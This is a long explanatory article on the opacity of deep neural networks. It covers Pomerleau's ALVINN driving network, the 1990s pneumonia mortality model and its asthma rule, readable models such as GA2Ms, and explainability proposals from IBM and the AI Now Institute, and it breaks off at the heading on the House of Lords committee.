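# The black-box problem in deep learning and the calls to keep opaque systems out of safety-critical markets

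## What makes a system a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose way of turning one into the other is secret or beyond their understanding. The term fits many of the programs that now read medical scans, score loan applications and steer vehicles. A large share of these are deep neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. A computer works out the units' numerical settings from examples. Such a network can be right nearly every time, yet its makers may be unable to explain how it reaches its answers.

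How much this matters depends on the harm an error can do. A use is high-stakes if an error can seriously harm someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood, and safety-critical if a failure can kill or injure people. An autopilot is both, while a parole decision is only high-stakes. IBM, the AI Now Institute (a research group in New York) and a committee of Britain's House of Lords have all argued, in different terms, for keeping systems that nobody can explain off the market or out of such uses.

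### A vehicle that steered by the grass

Dean Pomerleau ran into the black-box problem in 1991, as a doctoral student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. He was teaching a neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to drive, using camera images of the road and his own steering as training data. On a four-lane highway, he trained a network over about two miles and then let it steer. It kept to the road for about four miles, then swerved when it reached a bridge. Pomerleau recalled in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* that he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel.

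The network failed on the bridge, where a concrete barrier replaced the grass of the median strip, because it had learned to steer by that grass. In his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) printed the network's learned weights as a picture and found large ones attached to the upper corners of the camera image. Throughout training, the upper left corner had shown only the median grass. The patch looked bigger the further left the vehicle drifted, so its size was a good guide to how hard to steer right, and the network largely ignored the middle of the image. Guardrails also increased steering errors. On 32 test images that contained one, the average error was more than double the average for the whole test set of 180.

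Knowing the cause let him design a fix. He altered a patch of the training image in three out of every four presentations, usually near the upper corners, to imitate a passing car or a missing verge. The retrained network relied mainly on the painted line at the left edge of the lane. It crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles before the road changed width and the safety driver had to step in. A simpler fix, adding random speckle to the whole image, had made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane lines but left the large patch of grass visible.

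### How a network computes and how it learns

ALVINN is small enough to describe whole. The computer shrinks each camera image to a grid of 30 by 32 points and gives each point a brightness between −1 (darkest) and +1 (brightest). All 960 values go to each of four middle units, known as hidden units. These feed 30 output units, which stand for 30 steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the vehicle turns in the direction where the outputs peak. A deep network has more layers between input and output, but the principle is the same. Each unit does one sum:

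*a* = tanh(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

The *x*'s are the unit's inputs. Each *w* is a weight, which sets how strongly one input counts and in which direction. The constant *b* is the bias, and the function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Waibel counts 3,994 of them in *ALVINN*, a set of lecture slides on the system.

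A guardrail could upset the steering even though the network's arithmetic runs exactly as it did on the open road. Suppose, for illustration, that one corner pixel feeds a hidden unit through a weight of −0.5. Dark grass makes the input −1, so the pixel adds 0.5 to the unit's sum. A bright guardrail in the same place makes the input +1, so the pixel subtracts 0.5. If a few dozen pixels flip together, the hidden unit can change sign, and the peak moves along the row of outputs.

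Training sets the weights. For each image, the computer compares the 30 outputs with a target, a hump of values centred on the direction the human driver chose. An algorithm called back-propagation works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weight slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the outputs match the driver's steering. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, likened a modern network to a box with millions of knobs in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*.

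This procedure measures only the network's error, not whether the network found the right direction for a reason that a driver would accept. A network that uses the grass can have a lower total error than one that doesn't, because it does slightly better on nearly every image and very badly on only a few. Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have helped much, because bridges are rare.

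### Secrecy, training and the computation itself

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell, a sociologist who studies computing, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state keeps a system's workings to itself. The second is lack of training, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is the learned computation itself, which even a specialist with full access may be unable to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, likewise uses "black box" both for proprietary models and for models too complicated for any human to understand.

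These kinds of opacity need different remedies. Publishing a system's code and parameters ends only the secrecy. Readers without technical training would still need someone to teach them or explain the code. Specialists would have a long list of numbers, but the computation the network learned would still be opaque to them, and this is the difficulty particular to deep learning.

Even a small network can be opaque. Pomerleau built the driving network ALVINN himself and could see every weight, and it had only four hidden units. In one version, two of the four suppressed the correct output in almost every situation. They seemed harmful until he found that they also suppressed a wrong output, a more useful effect. Another version had never seen a left turn in training, but its weights looked unremarkable. He found the defect only when he fed it roads at many positions and angles and recorded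 the correct output unit's response, a method he named sensitivity analysis.

He concluded that neural networks are "not just black boxes", and his analysis of ALVINN supported this. But driving has two obvious quantities to vary, the road's position and its heading, and he warned that useful ones might be harder to find in tasks such as speech recognition. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithm a network has learned by studying its internal activity, is now applied to far larger networks. Scientific American reported that by 2017 the largest had nearly a trillion parameters. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told the magazine that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node and would be "completely uninterpretable to a human".

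A network is opaque partly because of its size and partly because what it has learned is not stored in any one place. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, compared this in Scientific American to the first digit of a phone number, which the brain probably holds in a group of synapses. Baldi was not troubled by the opacity, since people trust their brains all day without knowing how they work. The comparison is limited, because people know from long experience where human drivers tend to fail, and nobody had such experience with a network that steered by the size of a patch of grass.

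### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

One response is to replace the black box with an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. A short list of rules is the standard example. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, holds that no single definition of interpretability can serve every field, but that brevity often helps because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

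The other response keeps the opaque model and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Many of these methods use feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for the output. An input feature is a property of the input that the model uses, such as a patient's age. "Feature" can also mean a pattern that a network has learned to detect.

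An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. An explanation can match the output without being faithful. For example, if someone had explained the first highway network with the rule "keep the painted line at a constant distance", the rule and the network might have steered almost alike for four miles. The explanation would have looked excellent, but it would have been false because the network did not compute its steering that way.

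Rudin goes further, arguing that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. A simpler stand-in must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. This seems right for explanations that try to copy the whole model, but a statement about part of a model can still be true. For example, the statement that ALVINN's weights on the upper corners are large describes very little of the network, but it is faithful and was enough to point to a repair.

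### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The argument for accepting black boxes relies on the accuracy-explainability trade-off, the claim that a model people can understand must be less accurate than the best opaque one. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a version of this claim as a common view: many of the most useful AI methods are also among the least transparent. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. Readers often first encounter the idea in a chart from the US defence research agency DARPA, but the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes.

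Her evidence is narrower than the word "myth" suggests, because it mostly concerns data with meaningful columns, such as age or the number of past faults. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while the ability to interpret the results and then reprocess the data brought significant gains. ALVINN's longer run after the repair also followed from interpreting a model, although that model was a neural network that Pomerleau managed to read.

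*Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as "contentious in the literature". A common measure of performance is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Out of a thousand such pairs, the black box would put about 17 more in the right order. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the ranking is used to decide.

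The performance gap between opaque and interpretable models varies widely across datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every category equally. XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, beat logistic regression, a plain weighted sum of features, by 0.015 on one dataset and by 0.616 on another. But on that second dataset, a single decision tree came within 0.042 of XGBoost. Much of the apparent loss in performance from using an interpretable model can therefore come from choosing a weak one for the comparison. The tree's score also doesn't show whether it was short enough for anyone to read.

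*XNNTab*'s comparison covers tabular data, and even for such data, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tests 16 interpretable models, finds that guidance on how they compare "remains limited". For images, Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains but maintains that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy should be measured for each use.

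### Who needs to know what

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) takes up the argument that asking whether a system is interpretable requires specifying to whom. In the bridge example, Pomerleau, as the developer, had to know which parts of the image the network relied on in enough detail to retrain it. For a user behind the wheel, an instruction to take over at bridges would have been enough. People affected by a system they did not choose, such as a motorist in the next lane or an applicant turned down by a bank, want the reason in their own case and some basis for contesting it.

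Regulators have to judge how a system will behave in situations that have not happened yet. According to a 2009 work by Nusser, quoted by MIRI, safety specialists distrust neural networks even when they score well on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will perform well on every possible input. An accident investigator has to explain a single past event and needs a record of it. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, told Scientific American that after a serious crash it is "simply not acceptable" to tell an investigator or a judge that nobody understands why the car acted as it did.

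Winfield headed a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that tried to turn these differences into a standard. The draft, described in *IEEE P7001*, scores a system's transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For investigators, systems range from those where it is impossible to discover what led up to an accident to those that provide a very detailed timeline. The final version, IEEE 7001-2021, keeps five levels for each group, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Developers are not one of the groups because they are among the people who have to apply the standard.

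A robot with an excellent event log could thus score high for investigators and low for its owner, and the log would not necessarily show why any weight has its value. Some developers would accept even less explanation. Joel Dudley's team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York built a network that predicts diagnoses from health records. Dudley told Scientific American that "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes" and that the network's opacity was less of a worry as long as clinical trials could show the team's models to be safe.

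## The pneumonia model that was held back from patients

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could then treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit the others to hospital. Rich Caruana, a graduate student, trained a neural network that was the project's most accurate model. The team decided not to try it on patients because nobody could tell what it had learned.

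### Eight models with similar error rates

The main dataset covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on these patients, using 46 features such as age, asthma, breathing rate and blood chemistry. Each model was trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights, far fewer than the driving network ALVINN had. One of the other models used only nine features and ten parameters.

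The researchers counted the deaths among patients whom a model had marked as likely to survive, and did not report AUCs. For every model, when about 30% of patients were marked this way, fewer than 1.5% of that group died. When between 10% and 60% of patients were marked, no two models' error rates differed by more than one percentage point. The researchers estimated that reliably testing the difference between logistic regression and another model would require about 450,000 patients on average.

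The network's reputation for accuracy comes from a later paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). It reports that the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on this dataset, and 0.86 compared with 0.77 on a second one. The second dataset had 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used these patients' data to predict death within 30 days, severe complications or an emergency admission to intensive care.

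The wide margin on the second dataset was largely due to logistic regression's poor result. Its AUC was 0.828 with 1,200 training patients but fell to 0.774 with all 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. The best network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.863, but a readable set of 35 rules reached 0.851, and the difference was not statistically significant.

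### The asthma rule

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) presented the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One of its rules classed patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 as low risk. The project's doctors wanted the death rate in the low-risk group to be no more than about 1%. One version that met this target classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died.

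The program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the chance of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalled asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma are quicker to notice breathing trouble and seek care, and hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some directly to intensive care. Caruana said on a Microsoft Research (2018) podcast that the asthmatics had "almost half the chance of dying" of the other patients.

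The rule sets in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules with different voting weights, so nobody could have followed a whole model at once. But anyone could read a single rule, which was enough to raise the alarm.

Cooper and colleagues stated openly that the 1997 models assumed a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They needed this assumption because every patient in the main dataset had been in hospital. Asthmatics were a likely exception, because their low death rate in hospital depended on treatment that the model might lead doctors to withhold. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those patients had received the same care.

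Caruana assumed that his network had also learned the asthma pattern. That alone did not worry him much, because the team could have, for example, retrained the network without asthmatics or altered their recorded outcomes. He was more afraid of similar patterns that the rule learner had missed. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team therefore went forward only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight.

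Nobody seems to have checked whether the network had learned the pattern. The team could have done so without reading any weights, by changing the asthma entry in each patient's record from "no" to "yes" and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. This is close to the sensitivity analysis that Pomerleau used on ALVINN. With only 46 features, the team could have tested them all. Combinations are harder to check, because a network can treat asthma as protective in some patients and harmful in others, and 46 features already make 1,035 pairs. The fear of hidden errors was therefore reasonable, but the network was easier to examine than accounts of it usually suggest.

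### Reading and editing the asthma term

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model (GAM), a type that statisticians invented in the 1980s. A GAM gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The team also added terms for pairs of features, which makes the model a GA2M. For the risk of death, it has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

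Here *p* is the patient's probability of dying, and the left-hand side is the log odds. The constant β₀ sets the baseline risk. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature, and it can take almost any shape. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each *f*ᵢⱼ is a grid of values for two features together, such as age and cancer. The computer fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that explain the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model is 56 graphs and a constant. The graphs explain the model faithfully because they show the numbers that it adds.

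A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. The age curve adds 0.35 for a patient of 86, which brings the score to −1.85 and the risk to 13.6%. If asthma subtracted, say, 0.6, the score would fall to −2.45 and the risk to 7.9%, and the patient would look safer than average despite being 86 and asthmatic. A doctor who saw the asthma graph could set its value to zero, which would return the risk to 13.6% and leave the other 55 graphs unchanged.

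Choosing zero for asthma is a medical judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?*, a 2022 paper on editing such models, makes this change and describes it as conservative, since one could argue that asthmatics deserve an above-average score. An expert can redraw the graph with a positive value, but cannot get the right number from the main dataset because it contains nobody who stayed at home. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses adding a feature for the intensity of care and retraining the model. Asthma would then probably appear as a risk factor. This repair gets closer to the cause of the error, but a doctor has to decide on admission before the care begins, so someone would have to enter the care the patient would receive at home.

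Deleting the asthma column before training is riskier than setting the asthma term to zero in the trained model, because a retrained model could recover part of the pattern from chronic lung disease and wheezing, which are also among the 46 features. Caruana and colleagues listed deletion as a possible repair for the old network, but by 2017 Caruana was warning that removing such variables does not solve the problem.

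The other graphs supported his earlier fear. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers again suspected that early, aggressive treatment was the reason. Another graph showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because the database stored normal and missing values as zero. The age curve dropped after 100, where there were very few patients. *GAM Changer* (2021), which presents a tool for editing these curves, notes that many doctors would fear that relying on this drop could deprive very old patients of care.

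### The accuracy of the readable model

The GA2M had the highest AUC of the five models that Caruana and colleagues compared on the pneumonia data. The opaque models in the comparison, random forests and LogitBoost, each combine many decision trees. The researchers also tested the models on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | Type | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
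|---|---|---|---|
| GA2M | readable | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | readable | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | opaque | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | opaque | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | readable | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

*GAM Changer* gives similar figures for the same pneumonia patients: 0.853 for a GAM, 0.850 for XGBoost and 0.845 for a random forest. Neither comparison includes a neural network. If the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02, its AUC was roughly 0.86, about the same as the GA2M's. Caruana has also said that the new model matched the best of the old networks. On this task, the team would therefore have lost little or no accuracy by using a readable model, if a good enough one had existed in the 1990s. Evidence from other fields, such as the prediction of reoffending, is needed to know whether the same holds elsewhere.

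Much of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression came from its finer curves. Doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges for logistic regression. When the researchers used the same ranges for the GA2M, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The second task shows the limits of this kind of readability. The hospital supplied 3,956 features per patient, and the model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues picked three patients and examined only the six terms that raised each one's predicted risk the most. Such a list can explain a prediction to a doctor, but it would omit a dangerous term that lowers the predicted risk, as asthma did.

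### Would a trial have caught it?

In slides for an August 2017 talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a medical model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and asked whether it was safe to use. He answered that it was not, and that a human expert "MUST be able to understand and edit model before use". The pneumonia case supports his view that a high score on test data is not enough. It gives weaker support to his demand that an expert understand and edit the model, because reading a model is not the only way to find out what happens when doctors follow it.

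The asthma pattern accurately described the data. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths, with no influence over treatment, would have made better forecasts by using it. The pattern became dangerous only when the prediction was going to change patients' care. The 1990s rule learner, logistic regression and the GA2M all learned it, so readability did not prevent the error, but it did allow people with medical knowledge to notice the error before any patient was exposed to it.

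Cooper and colleagues had proposed a trial in 1997 in which randomly chosen doctors would see a model's predictions and others would not. The researchers would then compare how many patients each group treated at home and how those patients fared. The 2005 paper cites such a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

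A trial of the network might have revealed the asthma problem or missed it. Doctors who already considered asthma dangerous might have ignored the network's advice and admitted those patients anyway, and the overall result would then have looked good despite the fault. If they had followed the advice, any harm would have fallen on a minority of patients, and the overall average could have hidden it unless the researchers examined asthmatics separately. Reading the rule took far fewer resources than a trial would have and put nobody at risk. A trial can still catch failures that no reader would think to look for. Mammography, where opaque systems have gone through large trials, is a better test of relying on trials.

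Withholding a useful model can also do harm. At one setting, the network in the 2005 study would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home, of whom five had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, also with five dire outcomes. Cooper and colleagues projected savings of about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. But they assumed that the 132 of the 394 who had been treated in hospital would have done just as well at home, and the asthma rule had given reason to doubt that. The 35 rules ranked patients almost as well as the network, so the hospitals could probably have had much of the benefit without it.

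### How the story changed in retelling

The team never used the network on patients, but some well-known accounts describe it as if doctors had been using it. Crawford and Calo's *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016) says that it "instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home". A press release from the AI Now Institute (2017), which Crawford co-founded, refers to a system "used to triage pneumonia patients" that was missing a major risk factor, although asthma was among the network's inputs. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) correctly presents the harm as hypothetical, saying that asthmatics would have lost priority for a hospital bed if someone had used the model without interpreting it.

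The explanation for why the asthmatics survived has also become more definite in later accounts. Caruana remembers the doctors saying that hospitals "probably" admitted asthmatics immediately, while the 2015 paper states as fact that these patients usually went directly to intensive care. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* calls this "hospital policy", although the main dataset came from 78 hospitals. The explanation is plausible, but it began as the doctors' educated guess.

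## IBM, AI Now and the House of Lords: the calls to keep unexplainable AI off the market

The pneumonia researchers voluntarily kept their network away from patients. In 2017 and 2018, IBM, the AI Now Institute and a House of Lords committee proposed rules requiring similar restraint from others. The proposals differ in whom they would bind, which uses they cover and what a maker would have to explain, so a system could comply with one and violate another.

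### How IBM arrived at its rule

In January 2017, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented three principles for AI, covering purpose, transparency and skills. IBM published the full text in *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*. Under the transparency principle, IBM initially promised to disclose when and for what purposes it was using AI, the main sources of its data and expertise, and how it trained its systems, but not to explain particular decisions.

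IBM expanded its promise over the year. In June, David Kenny, the senior vice president in charge of IBM's Watson business, sent an open letter to the US Congress. According to Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks*, Kenny wrote that people have a right to ask how a system "suggests certain decisions and not others", and that the industry has a responsibility to answer. By October, IBM's government affairs staff presented explainability as a company principle. Slides by Hodac (2017) included it alongside a warning that over-regulating AI "freezes innovation".

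Those slides carry the name of IBM's "Data Responsibility" policy. IBM wrote in the policy that companies must be able to explain "what went into their algorithm's recommendations", and added that if they can't, their systems "shouldn't be on the market".

Rometty made this demand at Davos in January 2018. In *We need a new era of data responsibility*, she asked companies to be open about who trained an AI system, how, and with what data. "We must explain why its algorithms make the decisions they do," she wrote, and she argued that companies that couldn't do so should not have products on the market. She named no regulator, test or deadline. She appealed to other leaders in business and government to adopt the principles that, she wrote, IBM already followed.

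IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency repeated the demand for explainable AI but did not call for unexplainable systems to be kept off the market. IBM wrote that new technology "must be transparent and explainable", and that AI must be explainable if people are to use it for important decisions. Rometty's article had no exception for trivial uses, so read literally, it would have barred even a film recommendation service whose recommendations could not be explained.

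In January 2020, Hagemann and Leclerc (2020) turned the principles into a proposal for governments in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*. They wanted duties to grow with the risk of harm. They also wanted any system on the market whose decisions could have significant implications for individuals to be able to explain "how and why it arrived at a particular conclusion". This is close to Rometty's wording, but the measures IBM listed are much more modest. Companies would keep audit trails of their input and training data and publish documents on matters such as the system's confidence and errors, but would not have to reveal source code. Governments could give companies that met recognised standards some protection from liability.

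The pneumonia network could have met nearly every item on IBM's list. Its makers had the patients' records and knew how often the network was wrong at each setting. An error analysis might have been reassuring about asthmatics, because the network probably rated them as low risk, which matched the data. Nothing on the list would have required anyone to find out what the network had learned about asthma.

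### "Why" and "what went into"

Rometty's wording and the policy's are different demands, though CIO Australia's *Unexplainable algos?* quoted the article and the policy together as a single position. A maker can often list everything that went into a recommendation without knowing why the system made it. The pneumonia team, for example, could name all 46 features and the hospitals that supplied the patients. That list would have included asthma, but it would not have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

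"What went into" is also vague. It could mean the training data, the facts of the individual case, or the factors that counted in the decision. IBM's principles mention the training data separately and describe what went into the recommendations as most important, so IBM seems to have meant more than the data. If a company must also state how much each factor counted, and in which direction, the policy comes close to requiring an explanation of why the system decided as it did. The policy supports rules that would help people understand how a system reached its conclusion, but the threat of exclusion from the market follows only the sentence about what went in.

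"Why" is also ambiguous. The GA2M, the readable pneumonia model, shows exactly how much asthma changes a patient's score, but doctors had to explain why asthmatics survived more often. In the table, "why" has the narrower meaning of how a model gets from input to output.

| System | Can its makers list what went in? | Can they explain why it gave an output? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable pneumonia model (GA2M) | Yes | Yes, from its 56 graphs |
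| 1990s pneumonia network | Yes | No |
| ALVINN, after Pomerleau's analysis | Yes | In part |
| A simple scoring formula that a company keeps secret | Yes, but only the company knows | Yes, but only the company knows |
| A large language model with documented training data | Yes | No |

Rometty's wording would remove most deep networks from sale, while the policy's wording would remove very few, mainly those whose makers had lost track of their data. A company that refuses to explain a secret formula breaks Rometty's rule that companies must explain, but her penalty applies only to companies that *can't* explain. The policy likewise asks that companies be "able to" explain. Someone who lost a job or a loan because of a secret formula would get little help from either, although secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to end.

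### The rule and IBM's own products

When Rometty presented the first principles in 2017, her example was Watson for Oncology, a system that suggested treatments for cancer patients. IBM was then introducing it in India, China, Thailand, Finland and the Netherlands. TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2017) quotes her as saying, "You get this reach when those principles are followed". IBM said the world's best oncologists had trained the system.

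In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. According to STAT, doctors had trained the system on a small number of invented patients instead of real records. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, later cited the documents in testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee. She used Watson to argue that technology companies have limited insight into whether their products will harm people, according to Health Data Management's *AI technology comes under fire from critics in Senate hearing*.

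IBM could have passed its policy's test with Watson, since it knew who had trained the system and on what. That information was useful, because the use of invented patients gave critics a plausible cause for the bad advice without examining the software. But a rule about explanation doesn't keep unsafe advice off the market if the maker can describe where the advice came from. A hospital would have needed to know how often Watson's suggestions were wrong for patients like its own.

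IBM also began to sell explanations. In September 2018 it announced a tool that inspects AI software for unintended bias, for example when a lender turns down an applicant (Vanian, 2018, *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*). In December it released a broader platform, AI OpenScale. AIwire (2018) introduced that release with researchers' view that machine learning models could not yet provide the "how and why" of their answers. Eleven months earlier, Rometty had written that products without a "why" should not be on the market, a standard that would have excluded many of the systems OpenScale's customers wanted to explain.

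According to MC Press Online's *IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI*, the IBM tool lists the factors that pushed a decision one way or the other, the model's confidence, and the factors behind that confidence. A refused borrower might learn that a short credit history counted against the application and a steady income counted in its favour. This is feature attribution, which is more informative than a list of inputs because it gives the direction and size of each factor's effect. It answers Rometty's "why" only if it is faithful to the model's computation, and a clear dashboard is no evidence that it is.

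IBM had a commercial interest in how much explanation the law required. The documentation for its AI explanation tool said that a lender could "easily explain how the model contributed to the decision" if a customer or regulator asked. Computerworld Australia's *IBM claims new tool can ‘explain AI’ and detect bias* reported that IBM expected heavily regulated industries and government to be a key market. In an IBM survey of 5,000 executives, about 60% saw regulatory constraints as a barrier to using AI. A law requiring the kind of explanations the tool produces would have given those executives a reason to buy it, but one requiring a complete account of every deep network would have hurt IBM along with everyone else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Gizmodo in 2017 that IBM had "staked the company on AI" and feared government interference.

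Such an interest is a reason to compare IBM's claims with one another, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. IBM concedes in its principles that "bias can never be fully eliminated", but in a submission to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority it described OpenScale as a product that "automatically eliminates bias".

The gap is widest for large language models, which IBM now sells under the name Granite. IBM's *What is black box AI?* calls deep neural networks "inherently opaque" and counts language models such as ChatGPT and Llama as black boxes. According to IBM, publishing a model's code does not change this, because users still can't interpret what happens in each layer. Going back to simpler tools doesn't solve the problem either, because some tasks need an advanced model. IBM's *What is explainable AI?* adds that even the engineers who create such a model can't explain exactly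 what happens inside it.

If that is right, Rometty's statement would take IBM's own language models off the market, while the policy's wording would let them stay if IBM can account for their training data. The Trust and Transparency principles fall between the two, since they would allow a model that drafts emails but create problems for a customer who used the same model to rank job applicants. IBM's advice to such customers includes using governance software, which it sells. IBM admits that governance "might not make a black box transparent" but says it can help catch anomalies and misuse.

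IBM's most recent principles are softer. IBM writes that technology "should be open and transparent" and that designers should build AI systems to provide explanations. Both statements drop the earlier "must", and neither calls for removing a product from the market. But IBM has not renounced the older demand. A version of the earlier principles that mentions its current watsonx products still includes the statement that AI for important decisions "must be explainable", and IBM Research's *Trustworthy AI* still describes a need to look inside AI systems and understand the reasons for their outputs.

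### What the rest of the profession asked for

Few of IBM's peers went as far as Rometty. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association to which IBM belongs, published AI principles in October 2017. The ITI expected interpretability tools to play an important role in many contexts and urged governments to be cautious about new laws, but it did not propose withholding products that lacked such tools.

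The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, took a different approach. Its US policy council issued seven principles in January 2017. Under one, as summarised by the business technology magazine Baseline, organisations should answer for decisions based on their algorithms "even if it's not possible to explain in detail" how the algorithms produce results. Under another, they should provide explanations, especially in public policy. A hospital could therefore use an opaque model but could not use its opacity as an excuse if a patient came to harm. This accountability would give the hospital a reason to be careful, but it would come too late for the first patients harmed. It also depends on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to the model, which is hard when the only sign is a slightly higher death rate among asthmatics sent home.

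The IEEE, the engineers' institute whose transparency standard Alan Winfield's group drafted, was closest to Rometty on substance. More than 100 experts worked on the first draft of the IEEE's guidelines for ethical design, according to IBM's *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era*. The 2019 edition states that it should always be possible to discover the basis of a particular decision. But the guidelines were written for designers and gave nobody the power to stop a sale.

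### AI Now's limit on public agencies

The first recommendation in the AI Now Institute's October 2017 report was that core public agencies in high-stakes fields, such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, should stop using black-box AI and algorithmic systems. The recommendation covered software that agencies license from companies, systems they build themselves and pre-trained models that nobody has reviewed or validated.

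AI Now's main reason was due process. People denied parole or state benefits are entitled to contest the decision, but they can't do so properly if the agency doesn't know how its software reached a score. People can often switch to another bank or online shop, but they can't choose another criminal court or welfare office, which is a reason for a stricter rule in government than in the wider market. Rometty's article didn't address this difference.

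The recommendation is milder than its first sentence suggests. At a minimum, AI Now wanted agencies' systems to be open to public auditing, testing and review, and subject to standards of accountability. This would end secrecy but not necessarily exclude deep networks, because outsiders can audit and test a network they can't interpret. A state could arguably meet the minimum by publishing a neural network that scores defendants, along with its data and its error rates for each group, even if defendants were still given no reason for their scores.

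AI Now used "black box" mostly to mean secrecy and lack of review, while Rometty's "why" was about the learned computation. Many of the systems in American courts and welfare offices at the time were commercial products with undisclosed workings, so AI Now had chosen the problem that agencies could solve soonest. Agencies could require access for auditors in their next contract, but a contract could not get them an explanation that the company's own engineers did not have.

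### The Lords committee: mandate transparency, or delay

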